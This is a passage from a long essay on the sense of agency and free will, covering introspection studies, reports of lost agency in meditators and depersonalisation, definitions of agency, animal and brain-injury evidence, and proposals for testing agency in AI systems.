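The argument seems strong against the view that experiences have no effects, but it shows only that they have some effect. That would be true even if experiences influenced only speech. It would also be true if Wegner is right that the feeling of will helps people remember what they did and feel guilty about it, even if that feeling never causes their actions.

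### What experiments can settle

Experiments have shown that people who form conscious plans act on their goals somewhat more often than people who do not. Experiments could also test whether people need to be aware of the plan. Suppose researchers taught two groups to associate finishing breakfast with phoning the doctor's surgery, and only one group noticed that it was learning anything. If both groups phoned equally often, awareness would be unnecessary for the effect. If the aware group phoned more, whatever the brain does to make a plan conscious would probably contribute to the effect.

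That experiment would be hard to do well. Researchers usually keep people unaware of something by making it faint or brief, so the unaware group's lesson would be weaker as well as unconscious. The researchers would have to match the strength of the two groups' lessons before concluding that awareness caused any difference.

No such result would distinguish an experience from the brain process that goes with it, because Huxley and his opponents make the same predictions about who will phone. Deciding whether the experience is that process or something further takes arguments like Kim's and the argument from talk. People who think it is the process can say that the experience of planning led some of the extra women to go for screening, but those who think it is something further may not be able to.

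## How far introspective and meditative reports can be trusted

When people explain a choice, they sometimes give reasons that had nothing to do with it. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described a study in which 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair, but nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked why. When the researchers suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

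People will even explain choices they did not make. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After a few of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. In the remaining cases, they gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected, and some praised details, such as earrings, that the face they had chosen did not have.

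These results weaken the ordinary feeling of control as evidence that we control our actions, because people can feel sure why they did something and be wrong. They equally weaken the claim that our decisions play no part in what we do, because failing to notice a cause, as in Harris's exercise, is poor evidence that there was none.

Neither experiment shows that people are wrong about how things feel. The shoppers presumably did feel that they were choosing the best stockings. So "I don't feel that I decide anything" could be a reliable report even if "I don't decide anything" is not.

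Careful questioning can also improve reports. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the photograph experiment, but for some choices an interviewer helped participants describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps, so they evidently could remember much more about choosing than people usually volunteer. But remembering which face one liked is easier than knowing what made one like it, and a better memory probably would not have told the shoppers that they favoured the right-hand end of a row.

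### People who say that they no longer decide anything

*Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experiences* (Martin, 2020) contains the largest collection of reports that control is absent. Martin interviewed 319 adults who said they had been in a state like awakening or enlightenment for at least a year. Each had to belong to a community that accepted this claim. He found the first participants through books and public documents, then asked them to suggest others. Their average age was 54, and most were men living in the United States. About 14 per cent had never meditated. The interviews were in person, usually at home, and lasted 6 to 12 hours. They covered sense of self, thoughts, emotions, perception and memory.

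He sorted the reports into groups, which he called locations to avoid implying that some were better than others. The first four included about 95 per cent of the participants.

| Location | Sense of self | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger than the body, but still centred on the person | Present |
| 2 | No central observer ("no seer, only seeing") | Fading, more so over the years |
| 3 | Merging with God or with a consciousness that is everywhere | Present |
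| 4 | No individual self at all | Absent |

People at Location 4 said that they could not act or make decisions, and that life unfolded while they watched. They also reported no emotions and no thoughts about themselves. They included a doctoral student at a major university, as well as the professor and the executive whose cases Byrnes tried to explain. Participants at all the locations generally kept their old mannerisms, hobbies and politics. Many expected to have to explain the change to their colleagues, but found when they went to work that nobody had noticed it.

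In a few cases, Martin could compare what participants said with what other people saw. One participant, a retired doctor at Location 2, had lost his father and his sister within a week and was also having trouble with one of his children. Over dinner he said he felt deeply peaceful. Meanwhile, a second researcher took his girlfriend aside and asked her the same questions. She said he was sleeping badly, had little appetite and was much tenser than usual, and that his health was suffering. He had noticed none of this, although he had spent his career looking for such signs in other people. Two more participants under stress showed the same mismatch.

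An earlier version of the paper, quoted on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives another example, which the published version leaves out. Some participants said they had become more aware of their bodies, so the researcher watched them take private yoga lessons. When the instructor put her hand on a tense muscle and asked them to relax it, they often insisted that it was already relaxed.

Participants near Location 4 also underrated their own memory. They said they had great difficulty remembering their lives, but when questioned they recalled them about as well as the other participants did.

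Perhaps the most telling mistakes are the ones that participants corrected themselves. Some people at Location 2 said their individual self had vanished completely, but after moving to Location 4 they said parts of it had remained at Location 2. A minority did not notice their first transition for days, months or even years, including people who had been watching for it. Someone who can miss such a change while looking for it can probably also miss a faint feeling of agency and report that it has gone.

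People's certainty doesn't help to tell which reports are right either. Almost everyone preferred their current location and tended to see it as the ideal one, even if they had argued against it while at another. A well-known Buddhist teacher at Location 2 insisted that a man who reported no emotion or agency was stuck in a temporary meditative trance. The teacher reconsidered after one of his best students entered the same state, and later entered it himself.

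The study has serious limits. It had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people who claim awakening misjudge their stress more often than other people do. Participants volunteered, many on the recommendation of other participants, and their communities had already endorsed their claims. They may have learned from the same teachers and books how to describe what they felt. The interviewer also adapted his vocabulary to each participant's before he began. He identified the locations only after much of the interviewing, so he could not say exactly how many participants were at Location 4, though they were a small minority.

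He was not a neutral observer either. His paper lists his affiliations as the Center for the Study of Non-Symbolic Consciousness and the Transformative Technology Lab, and it appeared in a journal of the institute where he wrote his doctoral thesis on the same subject. According to Slate Star Codex, he also practises Reiki, a form of spiritual healing. The story of the dinner with the retired doctor is more believable than the general impression that his participants were doing well, because an author who wanted to flatter them would probably have left it out.

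### Meditators, hypnosis and Libet's clock

Interviews cannot show whether meditators are better than other people at noticing their intentions. To find out, Peter Lush, Zoltan Dienes and their colleagues at the University of Sussex compared meditators with people who are easy to hypnotise. *Hypnosis as self-deception; Meditation as self-insight*, by Dienes, Lush and colleagues, proposes that mindfulness meditation trains people to notice their mental states, whereas hypnotised people misjudge theirs.

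Suppose a hypnotist tells a woman that her arm will rise by itself, and it rises. Lush and Dienes (2019), in *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*, propose that she raises it intentionally but mistakenly thinks that she does not intend to. Some psychologists think instead that hypnosis weakens a person's control over her actions, but Lush and Dienes say that a large body of evidence is against this.

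If they are right, people who respond easily to hypnosis should have poor access to their intentions, and experienced meditators should have good access. The group tested this with Libet's clock. Highly hypnotisable people gave the latest W judgements, on average placing their intention after the movement itself. People who were hard to hypnotise gave earlier ones. Meditators reported becoming aware of the intention about 80 milliseconds earlier than non-meditators.

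The late judgements must be wrong if the intention helped to cause the movement, since a cause cannot come after its effect. It is less clear that the meditators' earlier judgements are more accurate, because nobody knows when their intentions began. Meditators might also expect an intention to come well before an action, since their teachers tell them to watch for it then. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same amount of practice and teaching only one of them that intentions come early.

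The meditators did worse on a different judgement, the timing of an action and its effect. Lush, Parkinson and Dienes (2016), in *Illusory Temporal Binding in Meditators*, measured intentional binding in eight Buddhist meditators with an average of 14.6 years' practice and in eight people of similar age who had never practised mindfulness. A tone followed each keypress by 250 milliseconds. The meditators judged the two events to be 169 milliseconds closer together than they were, and the others judged them to be 72 milliseconds closer. Most of the difference came from the tone, which the meditators heard 138 milliseconds early and the others 61 milliseconds early.

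To explain why people with better access to their intentions make a larger mistake, the researchers use the same weighting rule that describes how the brain combines sight with predictions about movement. Under this rule, the brain estimates the time of the tone partly from when it heard the tone and partly from when the key went down.

1. If its sense of the keypress has a noise of 80, the keypress gets a weight of (1/80²) / (1/80² + 1/40²) = 0.2. The tone then seems to come 0.2 × 250 = 50 milliseconds early.
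2. If paying attention to intentions cuts the noise in the keypress to 40, its weight rises to 0.5, and the tone seems to come 125 milliseconds early.

The noise figures here are only illustrative, but they show how a person who knows more precisely when she acted can be more wrong about when the tone came. The researchers also mention another explanation, that meditators predict the tone better and therefore perceive it sooner.

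The evidence for either explanation is thin. With 16 people, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in total binding runs from about 8 to 186 milliseconds. The weighting rule implies that the meditators' keypresses should have shifted less towards the tone, but they shifted slightly more, though the difference was too uncertain to mean much. The meditators judged the keypress more consistently than the other group did, as the rule requires, but they also judged the tone more consistently, and the data could not show whether the gap between the groups was larger for the keypress. An earlier study by Jo and colleagues found no significant difference in binding between meditators and others, but Lush and colleagues report that the two studies combined do support a difference.

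They also conclude that meditators have a stronger sense of agency, which seems to contradict people who say meditation took theirs away. But they did not ask their participants how much control they felt, and binding is a poor measure of it. The experiment may show that meditators are better at timing a keypress, but not that they feel more like its author, or that Harris is wrong about what he finds when he looks for an author of his own actions.

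Hypnosis makes it harder to interpret reports that no one is acting. In another experiment by the same group, highly hypnotisable people received a suggestion that their keypresses would feel involuntary. They pressed the key as instructed, said that it felt involuntary, and showed less binding. If the theory is right, they intended the keypresses even though they described them as involuntary. A meditator may describe her actions the same way because she has watched her intentions more closely than most people do. We can't tell from her words alone whether she has done this or is describing an intended act as involuntary, as the hypnotised people did.

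Some meditators seem to lose the sense of agency by giving up effort. Nave, Trautwein and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Boundary Dissolution in Meditation*, asked 46 meditators to alternate between keeping a clear sense of their body's boundaries and letting it dissolve, and interviewed them straight afterwards. Their sense of agency tended to fade as the boundaries did, and the deepest states came with passive techniques of "letting go", which reduce attention and the sense of agency. Before the study, the meditators had taken a three-week course partly meant to develop a shared language for these experiences. This probably made their descriptions clearer, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence than if they had arrived at the same words separately.

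### When the loss is unwelcome

People with depersonalisation feel detached from themselves and their bodies, as if they were watching themselves act. About 1 to 2 per cent of people have the condition, and many more have brief episodes when they are exhausted or short of sleep. Ciaunica, Ayache and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit and implicit sense of agency in depersonalisation experiences*, quote one person's description: "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control".

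This is close to what people said at Location 4. Clinicians often told Martin's participants that their experiences resembled depersonalisation, except that they were pleasant. But the two groups draw opposite conclusions. People with depersonalisation think that they are in control and that something is wrong with the feeling, while people at Location 4 are more likely to think that their earlier feeling of control was wrong and that its absence shows how things really are. Neither group can tell from the missing feeling alone which conclusion is right, so at least one is relying on something else, such as what a doctor or a meditation teacher has said.

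Ciaunica and colleagues screened 868 people online and compared 46 who often experienced depersonalisation with 47 who seldom did. Participants pressed the space bar, heard a tone up to 900 milliseconds later, estimated the delay and rated their control. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in their ratings or in binding (the perceived shortening of the delay), although the first group's ratings fell more steeply as the delay grew. None of the participants had been recruited as patients, and the groups differed in age and sex. The test may also have missed what people with depersonalisation lack, because it measured control over a tone and they mostly complain about their own thoughts and movements.

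Researchers can also study the sense of agency by weakening it on purpose. In *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency*, Bregman-Hai and Soffer-Dudek (2026) had students gaze at their own faces in a dim room for seven minutes, which makes some people feel detached or see their faces distort. In their second study, of 199 students, gazing lowered reported agency only in those who said they were prone to such states. But reading an article about Christian art also lowered it in that group. Of four measures based on the timing of keypresses and tones, only one differed significantly between the readers and everyone else. Bregman-Hai and Soffer-Dudek present these results as evidence that dissociation causes a loss of agency. That is plausible, but the results support it only weakly, since the reading was not supposed to affect the sense of agency.

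### Can anyone report that there was no self?

Some philosophers think we can dismiss the most dramatic reports without experiments. Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* that a person who reports remembering a selfless state contradicts herself, because remembering it as part of her own life presupposes a self.

1. A meditator says, "For an hour there was no self."
2. She is describing an experience that she remembers as her own.
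3. She can remember it as her own only if there was a self in it.
4. So if she remembers it, her report is false.

The third step is the weak one. Someone who finds a picture of an empty beach on her camera can work out that she took it, even though she isn't in it. Similarly, the meditator's brain could have stored the experience without a feeling of self in it, and she could now recognise it as hers because she can remember only her own experiences. The objection would work if whatever allows people to remember and refer to themselves always produced a feeling of self, but that is a further assumption. Depersonalisation gives some reason to doubt it, since people who experience it use the word "I" correctly while saying that they feel like nobody in particular.

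Metzinger's objection works better against the stronger claim "I do not exist", which cannot be true because somebody has to be saying it. But a woman can say "I have no sense of agency", and mean it, without feeling that she is the one speaking.

The claim "I cannot make decisions" falls in between. It does not refute itself, but what people do can be evidence against it. The interviewees at Location 4 agreed to take part in a study and, like the others, chose where to meet. They evidently decided if deciding means settling on an option based on what one knows and wants, but they may not have if it means feeling oneself do so. Harris could accept this description, since he denies only that people are the conscious source of their decisions.

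Meditators' reports may also be unreliable because memory fills gaps. A person who recalls an hour of meditation a day later may describe what her tradition says should have happened. Nave and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing people immediately after they meditated, but nobody can check the memory against the experience itself.

### Acting without the feeling of acting

Together, the reports make it likely that the sense of agency can fade or disappear while complicated action continues. Buddhists, Christians and atheists describe this despite their different beliefs, as do people who are frightened by it, and many of them had little to gain from saying so. How well people act in this state is less certain. Martin judged that his participants performed well in demanding jobs, but he did not measure their work or compare it with their earlier work.

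If the feeling of being the author of an action can disappear while the action continues, people do not need that feeling in order to act, and it is not what makes the body move. This also fits claim B, because if the brain adds the feeling to action by inference, it could stop adding it.

This evidence gives much less support to claim C, that conscious states do not cause actions, because the feeling of being an agent is only one conscious state. Participants who had lost that feeling still perceived their surroundings, and said that they could still use thought to solve problems, often better than before. The thoughts they had lost were mostly about themselves. A professor who no longer feels that she is the one preparing a lecture may still think consciously about what to put in it, and nothing in the interviews suggests that the lecture would get written without that thinking.

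One of the changes even counts against claim C. From Location 2 onwards, and severely by Location 4, participants said that they forgot appointments, though they remembered regular tasks such as collecting a child from school. Martin thought the deficit was real, and when he visited their homes he saw lists on televisions, next to doors and near toilets. Keeping an appointment depends on a distal intention, which people usually keep in mind by thinking now and then about what they have to do. These participants had lost most of their thoughts about themselves and their future, and they had trouble with the kind of action that such thoughts would help with. The brain change behind the experience could have caused both problems, so the forgetting does not prove that the missing thoughts used to help participants keep appointments, but claim C gives no reason to expect it.

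Routine may also hide other effects. A commenter on Slate Star Codex suspects that people without a sense of agency do well in familiar jobs but would struggle in new ones. Nearly all of these participants learned their skills before they lost their sense of agency, and nobody has tested whether they could learn a new skill as easily without it.

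## Can agency be defined, and recognised in others?

When Martin's participants returned to work after their experience had changed, their colleagues often noticed nothing. The colleagues could judge only from behaviour, as we all do with other people. One objection to the idea that agency is real starts from this fact.

1. People ascribe agency to others because of how they behave.
2. Any behaviour could come from a process without agency.
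3. So no observation can settle who or what has agency.
4. A claim that no observation could settle is empty.
5. So the claim that agency is a real capacity is empty.

Step 2 is stronger than it may seem. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything a person could type in an hour's conversation. It only looks up replies, which no one would call thinking, yet it could pass for an intelligent person. *The Internal Dynamics of Decisions* (2026) starts from the point that any recurrent network, in which activity feeds back on itself, can be matched in behaviour by a network in which signals travel only forwards. Anyone who thinks that agency requires feedback therefore has to measure the activity inside, because behaviour will not show whether feedback is present. The study did this with recordings of the cortex during decisions, and found that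 the activity changed mostly through the brain's own dynamics, not because of new input.

But step 3 does not follow from step 2. A fingerprint is evidence even though someone could have planted it. Block's machine is possible in principle, but a creature that worked like it would need a table with 2³⁰⁰ entries, about 2 × 10⁹⁰, to respond to every combination of just 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so we can be confident that no rat works that way.

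Step 4 is a version of a principle that the logical positivists defended in the 1930s and that few philosophers now accept. A particular oak had some number of leaves on a particular morning in 1415, even though nobody can find out how many. The principle also fails its own test, since no observation could settle whether it is true.

The objection would equally undermine the view that agency is an illusion. If the claim that people have agency is empty, so is the claim that they lack it, and anyone who says they lack it has to explain what is missing. The evidence for the illusion view also depends on knowing who did what. The I Spy ratings reveal a mistake only if the partner really stopped the cursor, and Faraday could correct the table-turners only because his lever showed whose hands were pushing. A defender of the illusion view could fairly reply that these are facts about which body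 moved, which can be established without a concept of agency. But that leaves open what people would need, besides bodies that move in response to their thoughts, for the feeling of agency to be correct.

### Four definitions

Step 2 mentions a process "without agency", which makes sense only if we know what agency is. Definitions differ most in how they treat simple cases. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a setting and switches the heating on or off. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in short runs with random turns between them, and turns less often when the food around it is becoming more concentrated, so it drifts towards food.

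On Davidson's theory, an agent acts because of its beliefs and desires. The thermostat and the bacterium have neither, unless we use the words very loosely. Davidson also excluded rats, arguing that a creature cannot have beliefs unless it understands that a belief can be mistaken, and that this understanding requires language. Many philosophers who accept his account of action reject this view of belief.

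Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde give a less demanding definition in *Defining Agency* (2009). An agent maintains itself as an individual, is an active source of what it does, and regulates its activity according to norms. A bacterium qualifies because it builds its own membrane and stays alive partly by swimming towards food, so there is a sense in which a wrong turn is bad for the bacterium itself. A cold room is not bad for a thermostat, and somebody else chose the setting. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) makes the same distinction in machine learning. A reinforcement learning program learns from what its behaviour leads to over time, but engineers write the reward function that determines which results count as good.

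Self-maintenance fits bacteria better than it fits some human actions. In *The architecture of Responsible Autonomy in biological and artificial systems*, the psychobiologist Verschure (2026) describes Noor Inayat Khan, a British wireless operator in occupied Paris. In 1943, after the Germans broke up her resistance network, London offered to bring her home. She stayed to keep the last radio link open, and the Germans later shot her at Dachau. Her decision was a clear case of agency, but it did not help to sustain her. Defenders of the 2009 definition can reply that it applies to the whole organism and not to each act, but then it does not explain what made this act hers.

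Dennett's definition ignores how a thing is built. An intentional system is anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance", meaning that we can predict much of what it does by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Dennett was willing to count the thermostat as the simplest case, though we learn almost nothing by saying that it "believes" the room is cold. Treating a rat this way is more useful, and with people we can hardly do without it.

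Byrnes explains why we see agency in things rather than defining it. He argues that, as with the woman drinking her coffee, the brain attributes a built-in unpredictability to them. A live mouse, unlike a rock, seems to have this unpredictability, but Byrnes holds that nothing in the mouse corresponds to it. Someone who could picture an animal as a huge number of tiny machines, and follow them all, would no longer have this impression.

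| Account | Thermostat | Bacterium | Rat | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson: beliefs and desires cause what it does | No | No | No, though many who share his theory say yes | Yes |
| Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde: it regulates its activity and so sustains itself | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dennett: the intentional stance predicts it well | Barely | Slightly | Yes | Yes |
| Byrnes: observers see agency in it | Seldom | Depends on the observer | Usually | Usually |

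The accounts disagree about whether bacteria are agents, but "agency" is still a meaningful word, just as "life" is despite disagreement about viruses. Byrnes's account is the biggest threat to this view, because it makes the appearance of agency depend on how much the observer knows. But that appearance includes both our surprise at the mouse's movements and our expectation that they will end in certain results, such as reaching the cheese. Unlike our surprise, the mouse's ability to find another way to the cheese when someone blocks its usual path doesn't depend on the observer. Someone who could predict its every muscle twitch would still see it take the new path.

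Whether step 2 is true also depends on the definition. It is false on Dennett's, since anything that behaves enough like an agent is one. On Davidson's, it may be true of any short stretch of behaviour, but beliefs and desires also affect what a creature does when its circumstances change, so experimenters can change the circumstances and observe how it responds.

### What a rat expects from a lever

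A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might be doing it to get the food, or earlier rewards might have created a habit, so that the sight of the lever now triggers a press, whatever the press leads to. The behaviour would look the same either way, but in *Instrumental Responding Following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell the two apart.

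1. Rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food pellet. Pellets of a second kind also arrived, whether or not they pressed.
2. With the lever out of reach, the experimenters let the rats eat one kind of pellet and then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, so that they developed an aversion to it. For some rats this was the pellet they had worked for, and for others it was the free one.
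3. The lever came back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

Rats that had an aversion to the pellets they had worked for pressed the lever less than rats that had an aversion to the free pellets. All of them had been ill, so illness alone could not explain the difference. The rats also could not have learned during the test that the lever now led to something unpleasant, because pressing it produced nothing.

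A small calculation shows why habit cannot explain this. Let the strength of the habit, s, change after each press according to

s ← s + 0.1(r − s)

where r is 1 if a pellet the rat likes follows and 0 if nothing does. After 100 rewarded presses, s is almost exactly 1. The rat becomes ill away from the lever, so s stays at 1 for both groups, and during the test it falls at the same rate for both. A rat that presses in order to get pellets instead relies on something like p × v, the probability that pressing produces a pellet times how much it wants one. The illness reduces v to about 0 for the pellets the rat worked for, so it has no reason to press.

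In 1982 Adams reported that rats that had earned 100 pellets stopped pressing after the devaluation, whereas rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. With enough practice, an action performed for its result had apparently become a habit. Researchers have had trouble reproducing this change, particularly in people, but the original devaluation effect is well established. Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson proposed in 1990 that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on both a belief that the action produces a result and a desire for that result. By that standard, rats sometimes act intentionally, and the evidence for this does not depend on verbal reports.

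A programmer could pass the test with a few lines of code that store p and v and press a virtual lever when their product is high enough. The code seems to have one of the features that distinguish acting for a goal from acting out of habit, but almost none of the others that a rat has. This seems more accurate than concluding, as some will, that the test does not detect agency.

### Following instructions without moving

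Devaluation helps to decide why a creature moves, but some people with severe brain injuries may have intentions and be unable to move. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State* (2006), Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a 23-year-old woman who, five months after a traffic accident, was awake at times but showed no sign of awareness. While she lay in a brain scanner, they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and at other times to imagine walking through the rooms of her house. When they mentioned tennis, activity rose in her supplementary motor area, and when they mentioned the house, it rose in regions that people use to find their way around. The researchers could not distinguish her responses from those of healthy volunteers.

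Critics suggested that the word "tennis" might have set off the activity automatically. Owen's team answered that the activity lasted the full 30 seconds until they told her to rest, much longer than the brain's usual response to a word. Martin Monti and colleagues (2010) later gave a better answer by asking another patient questions about his family and having him imagine tennis for "yes" and the house for "no", or the reverse. He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scanner showed no clear response for the last. The chance of guessing all five is 1 in 32. The word "tennis" does not by itself mean "yes", so he had to understand the arrangement and use it.

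In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Yelena Bodien and colleagues (2024) looked for such responses in 353 adults at six centres, using brain scans, electrical recordings or both. Of the 241 patients who did not visibly respond to spoken commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed instructions in a way that only the brain measurements detected. Among the 112 who did visibly respond, the measurements detected responses in only 43 (38 per cent).

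The second figure shows that a negative result means little. Suppose the measurements detect 38 per cent of patients who can follow instructions and give a false alarm for 5 per cent of those who cannot, though the 5 per cent is only a guess. If a patient has a one in five chance of being able to follow instructions before the scan, a positive result raises it to about two in three, while a negative result lowers it only to about one in seven. Although no single scan is proof, a positive one can raise the odds a great deal, so step 3 of the objection is wrong to treat anything short of proof as no evidence.

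These patients also count against step 1, at least if "behaviour" means what an onlooker can see. Because the patients did not move, their doctors reasonably concluded that they could not respond, but a new kind of observation showed that some of them could.

### Who was typing?

People also make the opposite mistake and see someone's agency in words that came from somebody else. In facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, often an autistic person who does not speak, as they type. Rosemary Crossley developed the method in Australia in the 1970s, and it spread through the United States in the early 1990s. People who had never spoken seemed to produce fluent sentences and poems. Some of the messages accused relatives of sexual abuse.

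One of the helpers was Janyce Boynton, who worked with a 16-year-old girl in Maine. When typed messages accused the girl's family of abuse, the speech pathologist Howard Shane tested the pair by showing each of them a picture the other could not see. When the girl saw a key and Boynton saw a cup, the typed answer was "cup". Boynton stopped using the method and has since written about how sincerely she had believed the words were the girl's.

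Douglas Wheeler and colleagues (1993) did a similar experiment with 12 autistic people and nine helpers. The typed answers named the autistic person's picture only if the helper had seen the same one. When the two had seen different pictures, any answer that correctly named a picture named the helper's. The great majority of other controlled studies found the same thing. In the laboratory version that Wegner and Wheatley describe, students also credited a partner with answers that the students themselves had produced.

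Shane and Wheeler did not need a theory of agency to find out who was writing the words. They changed what one person knew and watched whether the words changed. The words followed the helper's knowledge, so the helper was the author, whatever the helper or the girl felt. People who believed in the method and people who doubted it disagreed about more than how to describe the event, because the believers expected the girl to type "key" and she did not. The tests showed that the sentences were not hers, but they did not show that she had no thoughts or intentions of her own.

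### Identifying free will from the outside

List thinks we can also identify free will from the outside, by asking whether we have good explanatory reasons to see something as an agent that meets his three conditions. This resembles Dennett's approach, but for List the success of such explanations is evidence of agency and does not define it. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability to drive.

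On this test thermostats don't qualify, because we can explain them equally well as mechanical devices. List also excludes a simple chess computer that considers every legal move and picks the one with the highest score. We can describe it as a rule that turns each position into the next, without mentioning choice. But he concedes in a note that we may not have eliminated the idea of choice if we need the computer's scoring system to state the rule. This matters because nobody could write out the rule position by position.

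List applies the same test to AI systems. Critics say that a language model has no stable beliefs and only produces text that is statistically likely to follow the prompt. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate internal picture of the world could be very useful for predicting text, so whether a model has one is an empirical question. He cites work by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found units inside language models that encode location and time. Another objection is that these systems do nothing until someone prompts them. List compares them with a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. The objection has weakened since he wrote, because AI agents increasingly work for long periods with little supervision.

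List concludes only that a system would have free will if this were the best way to explain it, not that any existing system does. Having free will would not make the system conscious, because he defines free will in terms that an observer can apply, whereas consciousness is a matter of what something is like for the one who has it. He also thinks a being could have experiences without controlling anything. Moral responsibility, he says, requires more than free will, including a capacity for moral thought.

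Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency, partly because they pursue objectives that people have programmed into them. This disagreement is as much about the definition of agency as about the machines. Natural selection set many human objectives, such as eating, and we still think a hungry person is acting when she looks for food. The objection needs something like the 2009 definition, under which the goal of eating is her own because she would die without food, whereas an AI system is not threatened by failing at a task.

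List's own test has a different weakness. He says that if an AI system is so complex that we cannot in practice explain it without mentioning intentions, we have the same reason to call it an agent as in the human case. But whether intentions can be left out depends partly on who is explaining. If a system qualified as an agent only until engineers understood it better, its agency would seem much like Byrnes's surprise. Evidence like Adams and Dickinson's is safer, because a rat would still stop pressing for pellets it no longer wants even if we learned how its brain works.

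### Verschure's six capacities

Verschure, who helped build the wall-following robot in James's argument, thinks that free will is real and measurable. *The six capacities of responsible autonomy* (Verschure, 2026) proposes six capacities that come in degrees, rather than a power that someone either has or lacks. A university news release, *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (RUVID, 2026), illustrates them with a person who finds a lost wallet while running to work.

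| Capacity | What it contributes in the wallet example |
|---|---|
| Active decoupling | She imagines something she cannot see, such as the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | She weighs her own needs and goals, including getting to work on time |
| Leeway | She thinks of several options, such as finding the owner, going to the police or posting a notice |
| Normative self-governance | She works out what others expect, and holds back from what the norms forbid |
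| Diachronic integrity | She acts in keeping with the honesty she has shown before |
| Experiential ownership | She recognises the decision as hers |

Verschure also describes a mechanism in which the agent draws on memory to generate several possible courses of action, compares them and selects one. The agent then checks whether the selected course is coherent, well supported and clearly better than the alternatives. If it is not, the agent goes back to generating options. On this account, an act is free to the degree that the agent committed to it through this process.

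Verschure's proposed test, the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), would interfere with each capacity and check whether the right internal quantity changes before the behaviour does. Turing's test checks only whether a machine can pass for a person. In ESRA, leeway, for example, falls to zero if the system generates only one option or if its activity becomes unstructured, so a machine could not score well by behaving at random. Options count only if the system could have selected them. For each capacity, Verschure specifies a result that would refute his account of how it works.

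This is a sensible way to answer step 2. If two systems behave alike but only one has the mechanism, interfering with the mechanism should reveal which. The devaluation test follows the same logic, but without access to the inside of the system. That access is limited in people, and Verschure expects artificial systems to be easier to test because engineers can open and alter them.

The experiments could show that a system has these six capacities, but not that free will consists of them. Verschure says he is replacing a vague idea with a precise one. Whether the replacement is good is partly a matter of judgement, and some of his choices are debatable. He proposes that all six capacities are necessary, including ownership, which he defines as attributing actions and their results to oneself. If ownership has to be felt, the professor in Martin's study who reported no sense of agency would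 lack responsible autonomy, however carefully she prepared her lectures. She might have it if the brain can keep track of authorship without any feeling. Verschure also requires that an agent be moved by its own needs and not by a reward that someone else supplies, which settles by definition much of the disagreement between List and Formosa.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) makes a more limited proposal, as its title indicates. A necessary condition can rule systems out, but it cannot show that a system is an agent.

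### Unreal, relative or uncertain?

The objection does not show that agency is unreal, because agency can be detected if it is defined as acting for goals. Tests have corrected both kinds of error, by finding intentions in patients who seemed to have none and by tracing typed messages to helpers who sincerely denied writing them.

Whether something is an agent depends partly on how we describe it. A bacterium is an agent under some definitions and not others, and which definition we choose depends on what we want to explain. Whether a rat presses a lever for the sake of the food does not depend on our choice in the same way. Dennett made a similar point about people. He imagined Martians who could predict everything humans do from physics alone, without mentioning beliefs or desires. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he ordered 500 shares. But unless they also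 saw that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, such as by phone or by letter, they would have missed a real pattern in his behaviour, one that exists whether or not anyone looks for it.

Some uncertainty about agency remains in every case. It is small for a healthy adult or a well-tested rat, larger for a patient whose scan shows no sign of agency, and larger still for artificial systems built to behave like us. Consciousness is the hardest to establish. Monti's patient was almost certainly conscious, because his brain is like those of other people who can use a code to answer questions about their families, and they are conscious. A machine that gave the same five answers would lack that resemblance, and none of the tests of agency can replace it.
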